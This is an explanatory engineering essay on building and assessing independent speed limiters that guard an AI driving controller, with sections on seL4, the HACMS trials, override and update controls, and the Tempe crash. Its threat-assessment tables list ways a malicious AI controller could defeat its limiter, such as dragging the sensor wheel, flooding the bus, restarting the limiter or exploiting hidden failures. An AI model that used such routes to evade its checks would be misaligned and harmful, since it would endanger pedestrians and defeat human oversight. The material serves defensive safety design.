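A computer has checked each step of the proof. A related result shows, as testing could not, that no partition can ever gain more authority than the designers' access policy gives it. So if the AI's partition has no capability to write to the limiter's memory, nothing the AI does can change that memory, even if it knows the full design.

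The kernel's record is also good. Its developers report no violations of the specification in verified code since they completed the first proof in 2009. They have found defects in versions the proof doesn't cover, including those that run on several processor cores, and minor defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes for granted. It assumes that the hardware works, and that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. It also assumes that devices with direct memory access don't overwrite the kernel. If radiation flips a bit in memory, the guarantee no longer applies.

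A computer that runs a large driving model doesn't fit these assumptions well. It has many processor cores, but when seL4's developers presented their plans in 2024, the proofs covered only a single core. Its GPU also accesses memory directly, and seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration takes into account the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts such access. A maker can still use seL4 on such a computer, but has to support the parts of the safety case about multiple cores and GPU memory access by other means.

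The proof is also weaker on timing. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, June 2026) describes ongoing work toward a proof that covers the traces one program leaves in shared hardware such as the cache. A 2026 announcement on seL4's website reports a completed proof that the version of the kernel for mixed-criticality systems meets its specification on RISC-V processors.

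### The HACMS helicopter trials

The best practical evidence comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A red team of professional hackers first attacked the helicopter's original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke in within an hour. The team then reached the computer that flies the helicopter, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

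The helicopter had a flight computer, which controlled the aircraft, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and sent instructions to the flight computer. Engineers rebuilt the mission computer's software on seL4. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* describes two partitions, one with the security-critical code and one with Linux and the camera software.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers did most of the work in stages. They first moved the old software into a virtual machine, which added no security by itself. They then split it into parts and rewrote the critical ones as small programs that ran directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux, and the engineers expected it to have weaknesses.

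The red team had the source code and all the documentation, but it spent six weeks trying to break in and failed. DARPA then gave the team full control of the camera partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, and the team still couldn't reach the rest of the system.

In February 2017 the researchers repeated the test in flight over Arizona. According to DARPA, two test pilots were on board. Attackers used the compromised camera software to try to change the route and send the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace, and launched a separate attack from an infected USB stick. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation, and the pilots noticed no difference in how it flew.

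The result is impressive because the attackers started inside the computer and knew the design. In its final report, the red team found no breach of isolation in the verified components, though it described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack."

The trials are weaker evidence for a limiter that shares a computer with an AI controller, because they tested software separation and hardware separation together. The flight computer was a separate machine, with a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. Cofer and colleagues accepted the unverified system because the mission computer shielded the flight computer from the outside world. More recent work by Collins Aerospace (2025) keeps a similar split, putting seL4 into mission software for autonomous aircraft that communicates with the autopilot's own hardware over a network.

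The camera partition also had no authority to fly the helicopter, and the critical code checked the data that partition sent. An AI controller, however, needs authority to request speed in order to drive. A separation kernel will deliver a request for 40 mph just as it would one for 10, so the limiter still has to check each request.

### How a large driving model delays the limiter

The HACMS attackers tried to take control, but an AI controller could also delay a limiter just by doing its normal work. Large driving models use a lot of memory. In *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) could not fit the Orion model into a vehicle's GPU memory beside the rest of the driving software. They moved part of the model to the main processor, which cut its estimated peak GPU memory from 45 GB to 29 GB and allowed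 it to run. A software limiter would also run on the main processor, so the model's work there could delay it.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, ran typical robot tasks, such as mapping nearby obstacles, on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small computer whose processor and GPU share the same memory. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while a language model generated text on the GPU as they did alone. On a server whose GPU had its own memory, the language model didn't slow them down.

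Cutting the language model from 48 of the GPU's computing units to 8 barely helped. Pausing the model whenever a robot task needed to run still left the worst-affected task missing 84.8% of its deadlines, because the pause took effect only after the model finished its current piece of text. That took about 70 ms, and the tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 ms.

Zhang and Ma's own scheduler, Ripple, divides the model's work into much smaller pieces and starts each one only if the expected memory traffic leaves every robot task enough time to finish. This kept missed deadlines below the 2% target in all their tests. An occasional late check would do little harm to a speed limiter, because the next one follows within a fraction of a second. Ripple's greater weakness is that it modifies the software that runs the AI model, so a limiter that relied on it would depend on the component it is supposed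 to guard against.

Hardware can enforce the limits without the AI's cooperation. *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications* (Garofalo, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) describes a research chip with circuits that ration each component's memory traffic. Without rationing, heavy traffic from another part of the chip made a time-critical task 225 times slower than when it ran alone. Rationing cut the slowdown by a factor of 44, to about five times. Reserving more than half of a shared cache for the task brought it to 75% of its normal performance. In another experiment, two tasks with separate paths to memory both ran at full speed.

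How much these delays matter depends on the machine. If a limiter's check normally takes 0.1 ms, a 225-fold slowdown stretches it to 22.5 ms. A vehicle accelerating at 2 m/s² gains only 0.1 mph in that time, but a robot arm accelerating at 10 m/s² gains 225 mm/s, almost the whole 250 mm/s allowed for teaching. A limiter can avoid most of the slowdown if its program and data fit in its core's own memory, which is realistic for such a short program.

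Even the protective circuits cause some delay. Costa and colleagues found that competition for an IOMMU could make small data transfers take up to 1.79 times as long. Most speed limiters can tolerate this delay, but engineers have to include it when calculating worst-case timing.

### Configuration errors

A correct kernel enforces whatever permissions the engineers give it, including wrong ones. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* notes that a system of the helicopter's size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. One mistaken entry could let the AI's partition write to the limiter's memory. The HACMS researchers reduced this risk by automatically generating the settings from a diagram of the system, along with a proof that the settings matched it, but someone still has to check that the diagram is right.

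A limiter needs only a few permissions, so a reviewer can read them all. The AI's side needs many more because it uses cameras, network links and GPU software, and any of these could give the AI an unintended route to the limiter.

### When software separation is enough

Software separation can be enough for a speed limiter if the maker can show that:

- the memory protection covers the GPU and every other device that can write to memory;
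- the longest gap between the limiter's checks, measured with the full driving model running, is well within the delay allowed for the trip point;
- a circuit outside the computer cuts the motor's power and applies the brakes when the limiter's signal stops; and
- the machine can safely stop wherever it is, and exceeding the cap for a moment is unlikely to kill anyone.

A slow warehouse cart could meet all four. A separate chip is the better choice if the maker of the shared computer's chip doesn't document how its processor and GPU share memory, because nobody can calculate the worst delay without that information. A separate chip is also better if the company often replaces the driving model, since each new model loads the memory differently and the timing tests have to be repeated. Fast robot arms and road vehicles also need a separate chip, because a short delay or a single hardware fault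 can injure someone.

Dot belongs in this group because it shares streets with pedestrians, and a safety microcontroller is small compared with the computer and sensors it already carries. DoorDash could still run a second limiter on the AI's computer, set to a slightly lower speed, to slow the robot gently before the separate limiter has to act.

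## Controlling overrides, settings and updates

A speed limiter with its own sensor, power supply and processor still fails if something can override it. The override command might come from the AI controller, a technician's laptop or a software update.

### When the AI can overrule its limiter

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety*, describe a mistake they have seen in safety arguments for autonomous vehicles. Designers build a doer/checker system, let the doer overrule the checker, and still treat only the checker as critical to safety, although a fault in the doer can now cause an accident by itself.

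A simple checker uses rough rules, so it blocks some safe actions. For example, it might keep a wide buffer around obstacles and so refuse an alley only slightly wider than the vehicle. The share of safe actions that a checker allows is called its permissiveness. A tempting and easy way to raise it is to let the AI tell the checker that an action is safe, but that message is only as reliable as the AI.

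The equivalent in a speed limiter would be the emergency exception discussed earlier, which lets the AI controller lift the cap to finish overtaking. If the same misjudgment leads the controller both to command too high a speed and to lift the cap, the vehicle in the opening example exceeds its cap once in 1,000 hours instead of once in 10 million. The AI controller would then need the same integrity level as the limiter.

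Koopman, Kane and Black conclude that designers can make a checker more permissive by making it more complex, but then they have to build the added part to the same high standard. A speed limiter loses little by staying simple. Driving at 20 mph instead of 25 adds 72 seconds to a two-mile delivery and never leaves the robot stuck.

In a less obvious version of the mistake, there is no override signal, but the safety layer steps in only when the AI controller's self-test reports a fault or its heartbeat stops. Koopman, Kane and Black object that a timer in the AI's computer can keep producing the heartbeat after much of the driving software has crashed. A fault can also disable the self-test, and even a correct pass shows at best that the AI is working as designed, when the design itself may be unsafe. A limiter can reasonably stop the vehicle when the heartbeat is missing, but it should still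 enforce the speed limit when the heartbeat is normal.

### The disabled brakes in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an SUV driven by Uber's experimental software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with its own automatic braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but turning on Uber's software disabled it.

The US transport accident investigators published their findings in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's own data show how the last seconds went:

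| Time before impact | Speed | What Uber's software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Recognized an emergency and held back braking for one second |
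| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0 s | 39 mph | Hit her |

Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless maneuvers. The software also limited how hard the car could brake, to 7 m/s², and how quickly the braking could build up. If braking within those limits could not prevent a collision, the car did not brake hard merely to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to do that. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash.

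By a rough calculation, the car was 22 m away when the software recognized the emergency. Braking at once at 7 m/s², with the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed, would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. That would have lowered the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 80% to 27%, based on the injury curve for cars.

Volvo and Uber gave the investigators two reasons for switching off Volvo's system. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from two systems. Uber had earlier said it wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior," according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018). The explanations are compatible, since conflicting commands could make a car brake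 erratically.

Volvo then simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the point of impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo was judging its own product, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was going about that fast. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, repeated the scenario on a track with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it, so Volvo's system would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

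The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection and increased the risk of testing on public roads. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one, leaving one person to back up software that its developers expected to make mistakes.

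Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, with Volvo's braking active. The companies had solved both technical problems by moving Uber's radars to another frequency and agreeing on when each braking command takes priority. Uber also removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

A speed limiter would not have prevented this crash, because the car was within both the posted limit and Uber's own maximum of 45 mph. But the crash is still a lesson for limiter designers, because Uber, with the car maker's help, had set up the car so that engaging the AI turned off the system that checked it. A limiter needs the opposite arrangement, in which the AI controller can drive only while the limiter is working.

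### Service tools and caps fixed at manufacture

People can also change a cap while the vehicle is parked. *Speed Limiters* (Clarke, 2007), a letter to the Canadian government on behalf of North American truck makers, describes how a technician plugged a diagnostic tool into a port in the truck's cab and entered a new maximum speed. The software cost about $450 and the hardware up to $700. Changing the setting usually required a password, which the maker gave to the truck's owner.

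The maker has to protect the calibration values and the trip point as carefully as the cap, because a wrong calibration value makes the limiter measure speed incorrectly. A truck's computer, for example, calculates speed from the rotation of a shaft, using the tire size and axle ratio entered in its settings. Suppose a delivery robot's wheels are 1.5 m around and someone enters 1.2 m. The limiter then measures 20 mph when the robot is going 25, even though the stored cap is still correct.

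A cap fixed at manufacture is the hardest to raise, because there is no password to leak and no setting to change. Clarke objected that permanent settings would probably make the existing engine computers obsolete. In a companion letter, the engine makers' association added that its members couldn't know which truck an engine would go into or where it would operate. These objections are weaker for a delivery robot, whose maker chooses the wheels and gears. But if the cap proves too high, someone has to replace a part in every robot. A good compromise is to fix the maximum permanently and let a service tool set any lower value.

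A physical switch inside the limiter's housing can protect the adjustable speed cap. The memory can't accept a new value unless someone opens the housing and moves the switch. Software can't move it, so neither the AI controller nor a remote attacker can raise the cap. At 15 minutes per robot, changing a fleet of 2,000 takes 500 hours, but the slow pace means a wrong value is likely to show up in the first few robots before it reaches the rest. The switch doesn't identify who moved it, so the maker still needs a password or key for each technician.

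### Remote updates

A remote update can change every vehicle in a fleet overnight. This is useful when a speed cap must be lowered quickly, and companies already change speed settings this way, as Tesla did with its speed margin. But a single mistake or intruder could also raise the cap on every vehicle at once. Attackers have reached both vehicle controls and industrial safety systems over networks.

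Makers usually protect updates by signing them. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature from the new program, and the limiter checks the signature with a matching public key before installing the update. The update can then safely pass through the AI's computer, because altering one bit makes the check fail. The limiter has to do the checking itself. It also has to reject older versions, or someone could reinstall a signed program with a higher cap. It should accept updates only when the vehicle is parked and keep the motor off until the new program is running.

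A valid signature shows who issued the limiter's program, but not whether the speed cap in it is correct. An engineer could type 30 instead of 20 and sign the mistake. Two-person approval guards against this if the limiter requires signatures from two people with separate keys. The second signature adds little protection if both people report to a manager who wants faster deliveries, so it should come from an independent team. After the Tempe crash, Uber made its operational safety team independent of the teams that developed and tested the software.

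Engineers also need to keep a record of the exact software and settings in every vehicle and review each change against it, a practice called configuration control. The review has to include changes outside the limiter. If a motor update raises the maximum acceleration from 2 to 3 m/s², the overshoot in the earlier example grows from 1.4 to 2.2 km/h. The robot can then exceed its 20 mph cap even though nobody has changed the limiter.

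The simplest choice is to give the limiter no remote connection. A program with one rule rarely needs updating, and the AI controller can still receive new software as often as its maker likes. This is probably best for a small fleet, but a company with robots in many cities may prefer signed remote updates that can lower the cap but never raise it.

### User menus and emergency overrides

A settings menu is the easiest way to get a higher speed, because the person using it is often the one who wants to go faster. Police in Mannheim, Germany, say riders often remove an e-scooter's limit by ticking a box in its phone app (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Getunte E-Scooter*, 2026). A menu should therefore offer only speeds below the cap. A shop owner could still slow a robot down for a crowded street without calling a technician.

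Emergency overrides are harder to rule out. A driver can override speed assistance by pressing the accelerator, but a driverless vehicle has nobody to do that. If the AI controller can trigger the override, the design repeats the mistake of letting the AI's commands override the limiter. A remote operator could trigger it instead, but would need a reliable connection and enough time to understand the scene.

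The speed-limiting devices that Virginia courts order for reckless drivers let the driver exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time the car is started, according to Hurd (2026) in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*. The device enforces these bounds itself, so the driver can't extend them.

If a robot's AI controller had the same allowance, engineers would have to assume that it might use all of it at the worst moment. The real cap would then be 25 mph rather than 20, which nearly doubles a pedestrian's risk of serious injury. Engineers would also have to prevent the AI from restarting the limiter, because each restart would renew the allowance.

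In many emergencies, a vehicle or robot needs to move but doesn't need to go faster than usual. If a limiter has stopped a robot on a railroad crossing, the robot needs to get off the tracks, and at 3 mph it can travel 5 m in about four seconds. A remote operator could have a release that allows only walking pace, so that a fault in the release could cause a slow collision but not a fast one.

### Keeping a log of changes

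None of these controls prevents every improper change, so the limiter should also keep an event log. Clarke knew of one manufacturer whose engine computer counted changes to the speed setting but didn't record the earlier values. A useful log records every use of an override and, for each change, the old and new values, the time and the people who approved it.

The electronic logs that record American truckers' driving hours show why it matters who keeps the log. Inspectors recorded 58,382 violations for false duty records in one year, according to Transport Topics' *CVSA Will Target ELD Tampering in May Roadcheck*. Dills (2026), in *How troopers tackle remote ELD manipulation, 'chameleon' operations*, reports that some carriers alter their logs afterward, sometimes with help from the logging system's provider. Tennessee inspectors have seen logs altered while the truck was stopped in front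 of them.

A limiter can make changes to its log detectable by adding to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the next entry's code no longer matches. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every code, so an outside body needs to receive a copy of each entry as the limiter writes it. The log does not slow the vehicle, so it can supplement a switch or a signature but not replace either.

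### How often people remove speed limits

The clearest figure on limiter tampering comes from trucks. Transport Canada reviewed three countries that had required limiters on heavy vehicles for more than ten years. In Australia, an estimated 10% to 30% of heavy vehicles had limiters that had been tampered with. Officials in Britain and Sweden acknowledged the problem but kept no statistics. Drivers tampered with limiters to gain a competitive advantage. On an 800 km trip, driving at 110 km/h instead of 100 saves about 44 minutes.

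The estimate is well over a decade old, but tampering continued. NHVR's *Don’t tamper with your life* (2021) announced an Australian campaign against it, and South Australia bans even possessing a device designed for tampering, according to NHVR's *Engine remapping*. Clarke, by contrast, told the Canadian government that truck makers knew of no common tampering. At the time, most North American owners could choose their own setting, so they had little reason to tamper.

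Counts for e-bikes and scooters are more recent but harder to interpret, because they depend partly on how hard the police look and don't show the share of riders who tamper. Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg found 363 modified e-bikes in 2025, up from 291 the year before, with about the same number of checks. The state doesn't count modified scooters, although police in two of its cities consider them a growing problem. In London, the Metropolitan Police (2026) seized more than 2,500 illegal e-bikes and e-scooters in roughly the first half of 2026, compared with more than 2,200 in all of 2025.

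Even 10% would be far too high for a safety device. The earlier example assumed the limiter was out of action for one hour in 10,000. If people have disabled it on one vehicle in ten, it is out of action 1,000 times as often.

The company running an AI controller is paid for deliveries, even though the controller isn't. Figures for truck drivers don't transfer directly to such a company, because a large operator has more to lose from getting caught than a single driver, but its managers can change every vehicle it owns with one decision.

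Inspectors can catch tampering more reliably by measuring a vehicle's top speed than by reading its settings. London's police test bikes on rollers at the roadside. A Polish draft law would let officers do the same with scooters and bar any with a hidden illegal speed setting from the road, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Police to test scooters and e-bikes for unlocked equipment* (2026). It would also let the authorities fine importers and retailers and withdraw illegal models from sale, which would put pressure on the companies that make tampering easy.

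### Who should set the cap

| Who decides | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Knows the brakes, the sensors and the calibration | Wants to sell to customers who may prefer speed |
| Operator | Knows the streets and sees the near misses | Earns more from faster trips |
| Owner | Bears much of the cost and can control the password | May lack the expertise, and may also be the operator |
| Regulator | Gains nothing from faster trips and can set one rule for everyone | Acts slowly and knows less about each machine |

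In 2007 the engine makers argued that only a vehicle's owner should be responsible for complying with a speed limiter law, since only the owner knows where the truck will operate. That is a good reason to let the owner choose a lower setting for a particular road, but not to let the owner control the maximum, because the Australian estimate suggests that many of the people who control a truck will raise its limit when doing so is profitable.

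Regulators make mistakes too, because a cap changes riders' behavior as well as their speed. Cicchino, Chaudhary and Solomon (2024), in *How are e-scooter speed limiter settings associated with user behavior*, observed 2,004 riders in Washington, where rental scooters had a 10 mph cap, and Austin, where the cap was 20 mph. On streets without bike lanes, riders in Washington were 51% more likely to use the sidewalk. This figure is adjusted for differences in surroundings, but a comparison of two cities can't establish that the cap caused the difference. The result still suggests that a low cap can protect riders from cars while exposing pedestrians to more scooters.

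City rules like these are easier to apply to rental scooters than to private ones, according to American City & County's *Research highlights safety tradeoffs of electric scooter speed limiters*. A driverless delivery fleet is like a rental scooter fleet in that one company runs many machines and a city can require the speed cap as a condition of operating.

Authority over speed limits is best divided among the regulator, the maker and the operator. The regulator sets the highest speed the law allows for each type of vehicle. The maker fixes a maximum at or below that level, based on braking and crash tests. The operator can lower the cap for a particular area but cannot raise it above the maker's maximum. Raising that maximum would require new tests and the regulator's approval, whether a manager requested the change independently or because an AI had persuaded them.

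DoorDash both develops and operates its Dot robots, so dividing authority between maker and operator would leave every decision inside one company. The second approval for a higher speed cap would have to come from outside DoorDash, perhaps from the city that permits the robots or from an independent test laboratory.

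## Testing the limiter and judging the safety claim

An outside assessor who has to approve a robot's speed cap can't take the maker's word that the limiter works. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) recommend assuming that the doer knows the whole design and maliciously tries to cause harm in the worst way it can. The assessor can start by asking whether it could succeed. If it could, the doer is itself critical to safety, and engineers have to build it to a matching integrity level. A maker who replies that such behavior is unlikely needs strong evidence.

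### The malicious-doer test on a delivery robot

The AI controller could still cause harm with the limiter in place, because the limiter controls only speed. The limiter supports only the claim that no action by the AI controller can take the robot above 20 mph. To check that claim, the assessor goes through everything the AI controller can reach and asks what a malicious controller could do with it.

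| What the AI controller can reach | The worst it could do | What has to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Torque request | Request full torque all the time | The limiter cuts motor power at the trip point |
| Data bus | Send torque requests straight to the motor | A separate cable from the limiter to the motor electronics |
| Wheel brakes | Drag the wheel that carries the speed sensor, so that it reads low | A second sensor of a different kind |
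| Battery | Draw enough current to pull down the limiter's supply voltage | A voltage monitor that stops the robot |
| Restart command | Restart the limiter while the robot is moving | Motor power stays off until the limiter has checked itself |
| Update files | Alter the limiter's program on its way through the AI's computer | A signature check inside the limiter |
| Repeated speeding | Trip the limiter hundreds of times a day and wear out its relay or brakes | A full stop after several trips, and regular inspection |

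The attack through the brakes is easy to miss because the AI controller doesn't tamper with the sensor. If the controller brakes the wheel the sensor measures so that it turns 10% too slowly, the sensor reads 18.7 mph when the robot is moving at 20.8 mph. A limiter that also has a ground radar, and acts on the higher of the two readings, avoids this error.

If any row lacks a good answer, the claim fails and the maker has to close that route. The table lists only the attacks somebody thought of, so the assessor still has to test the robot.

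### A test sequence with pass criteria

The assessor should write down the pass criteria before the first run and measure speed with an instrument that isn't part of the robot. The times below suit the robot in the earlier examples, which accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and has a limiter that takes 0.2 s to act.

| Test | What the assessor does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Full throttle on level ground | Replaces the AI's output with a constant request for maximum torque | The speed never exceeds 20 mph, and motor power is off within 0.2 s of the trip |
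| Full throttle downhill | Repeats this with a full load on the steepest permitted slope, with the AI's braking disabled | The speed never exceeds 20 mph, and the limiter's own brakes then slow the robot |
| Failed sensor | Unplugs one speed sensor at 15 mph and requests full torque; in later runs, freezes its reading or makes it read 10% low | The speed never exceeds 20 mph, the robot begins to stop within 0.5 s, and it won't drive again until someone repairs it |
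| Frozen AI computer | Halts the AI's processor while its last request is for full torque, once with the heartbeat lost and once with an imitation of a normal heartbeat | Without the heartbeat, the robot begins to stop within 0.5 s; with it, the limiter acts as it did on level ground |
| Flooded bus | Sends top-priority messages nonstop from the AI's computer, including torque requests addressed to the motor | The limiter responds as fast as before, and no request reaches the motor except through the limiter |
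| Limiter without power | Pulls the limiter's fuse while the robot is moving | The motor loses power and the brakes engage |
| After an update | Tries to install altered, unsigned and outdated programs, then installs a genuine one and repeats every other test | The limiter rejects the bad programs, its settings match the maker's record, and the robot passes every test again |

The downhill test would catch a limiter still set to the earlier trip point of 18.7 mph, which suits only level ground. On a 10% downhill slope, with a sensor that reads 2% low, the robot would reach 20.4 mph before that limiter took effect, so the trip point has to come down to 18.3 mph.

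Repeating a test strengthens the result, but only up to a point. By the formula from the first section, 59 clean runs in a row show with 95% confidence that the limiter fails in less than 5% of such runs. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 runs. These tests are good at exposing design errors, which show up nearly every time, but they provide almost no evidence about a part that fails once in ten million hours.

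Kane and colleagues also warn that if a maker fixes each fault and reruns the same tests until the system passes, the system is free only of the bugs those tests can find. An assessor should therefore keep some tests hidden from the maker, such as one on a different slope or one with a sensor that reads 7% low instead of 10%.

### Fault injection inside the limiter

The sequence above disables whole components, but fault injection can also test much smaller faults inside the limiter. Engineers flip single bits in its memory, short a pin to its neighbor, break one wire or delay one message, and then request full torque. Either the fault is harmless, the limiter detects it and stops the robot, or the fault goes undetected and the limiter keeps running but can no longer limit the robot's speed.

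Suppose engineers inject 10,000 bit flips into the limiter. Of these, 6,000 make no difference, the limiter detects 3,960, and 40 go undetected and leave it running with, say, a wrong trip point. Only those 40 are dangerous. The limiter has detected 99% of the flips that mattered, a figure engineers call diagnostic coverage. If faults that matter arise once every 100,000 hours, 99% coverage leaves one undetected every 10 million hours, and 90% coverage leaves one every million. The coverage figure depends on which faults engineers inject, and real faults don't necessarily resemble random bit flips.

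Lindland (2023), in *An Overview of ISO 26262 Road Vehicle Functional Safety (Part 2)*, recommends injecting faults during a complex vehicle maneuver. The protection must finish responding within the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazard. A robot passing 18.7 mph at full acceleration on level ground takes about 0.3 s to reach 20 mph, so a check that runs once a second would be too slow.

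### Periodic tests for hidden failures

A limiter may not have to act for months, so welded relay contacts can go unnoticed all that time. Some checks can run automatically. For example, the limiter can open its relay each time the robot starts and confirm that the contacts have moved. Lindland adds that software should periodically check the diagnostics too, because a failed diagnostic circuit can't report faults.

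Detecting other failures requires a full test, in which a technician puts the robot on rollers and drives the wheels past the trip point. If the test is done every 2,000 operating hours, a robot working ten hours a day is tested about every 200 days. A technician or the limiter should start the test, not the AI controller, and the test mode must have no way to raise the trip point.

A test that misses some failures is less useful than it appears. Suppose it misses one kind that accounts for 10% of the limiter's failures, and the robot works for 20,000 hours. Those failures then stay hidden for an average of 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, which nearly doubles the limiter's average chance of being broken.

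### Calculating the hazard rate

The opening example assumed how often the limiter was broken, but an assessor can calculate it. Suppose the AI controller commands too much speed once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ per hour), the limiter fails unnoticed once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), and a technician tests the limiter every 2,000 hours.

A failure can happen at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, or 1,000 hours. The limiter's chance of being broken when the robot needs it is therefore

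10⁻⁷ × 2,000 / 2 = 10⁻⁴.

Multiplying this by the AI controller's rate of bad commands, as in the opening example, gives

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

or once in 100 million hours.

If a common cause, such as a faulty update to both components, also occurs once in 10 million hours, the total rises to 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eleven times the original rate. Ten of every eleven breaches then come from the common cause, so testing the limiter twice as often would lower the total by only about 5%.

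The calculation so far assumes that the AI controller's bad commands come at random. A limiter failure typically stays hidden for 1,000 hours, and there is about a one in ten chance of a bad command in that time, so most failures are repaired before they matter. If the controller instead exploited each limiter failure as soon as it occurred, every failure would lead to a breach, and the breach rate would rise to 10⁻⁷ per hour even without a common cause.

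The table shows what these rates mean for a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 3,000 hours a year.

| Assumption | Breaches of the cap per hour | For the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Random bad commands, no common cause | 10⁻⁸ | One in 33 years |
| Random bad commands and a common cause | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | One in 3 years |
| AI exploits every limiter failure, no common cause | 10⁻⁷ | One in 3.3 years |
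| AI exploits every limiter failure, and a common cause | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | One in 1.7 years |

More frequent testing doesn't help against an AI controller that exploits failures, because the controller will break the speed limit before the next test. The maker has to design the limiter to fail less often or to stop the robot as soon as it fails. A second limiter also helps. If two limiters each fail once in 10 million hours, independently of each other, the rate at which both are broken at once is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. But if 5% of one limiter's failures also disable the other, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, 250 times higher. The two limiters should therefore work in different ways, as a microcontroller and gearing do.

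The last row of the table is also the most useful to an assessor, who can use it without assuming anything about how often the AI controller misbehaves. Even a controller that requested full speed all day would exceed the cap no more often than the limiter failed or a common cause occurred. If that rate is acceptable, the maker can retrain the AI without recalculating the rate, provided the new version doesn't accelerate harder or create a new common cause.

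### Where the numbers come from

The AI controller's rate is the easiest to measure. The limiter can log each time it acts, and 30,000 hours without a trip would support a rate of at most once in 10,000 hours, with 95% confidence. The fleet in the example runs that many hours in four days. But each retraining makes this evidence out of date, and it can't reveal an AI controller that behaves well until the limiter fails.

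Nobody can measure the limiter's failure rate before the robot goes on sale, because that would take 30 million hours without a failure, or ten years for the same fleet. Engineers instead add up the known failure rates of its parts and multiply by the share of faults that its diagnostics miss. The result leaves out design errors and wrong settings. AECL's one-in-100-billion figure for the Therac-25 was this kind of estimate, so an assessor should ask what each rate includes and where it came from.

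The common-cause rate is usually the least certain of the three, and in the example it determines the result. The assessor can at least list everything the AI controller and the limiter share, from the battery to the engineer who signs the updates, and ask the maker to justify a rate for each item.

In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević modeled a doer/checker design for automated cars and proved properties of it by computer. In their model, the doer may fail in any way. But they assume that the doer and the part of the checker that judges where the car can safely go never fail at the same time, and that the final check fails only by blocking everything. They also leave out the case in which the checker wrongly passes an unsafe command. The proof is useful because it states these assumptions exactly, but the assessor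 still has to examine hidden failures and common causes separately, because they can make the assumptions false.

### How the standards share the burden

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and the car industry's ISO 26262 grew out of it. IEC 61508 treats the equipment's ordinary control system, here the AI controller, separately from the system that protects people. If engineers haven't built the control system to the standard, they can't claim that it has fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, however good its record. The example's figure of one per 10,000 hours is within that limit, and the limiter has to provide the rest of the protection.

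The standard grades a protective system by its chance of failing when needed if it has to act no more than once a year, and by its rate of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often. The example's 10⁻⁴ chance of failure falls at the top of level 3 on the four-level scale, but a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour only reaches level 2. The same limiter therefore drops a level if the assessor stops assuming that the AI controller rarely misbehaves. For either grade, the system must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers specify, build and check it.

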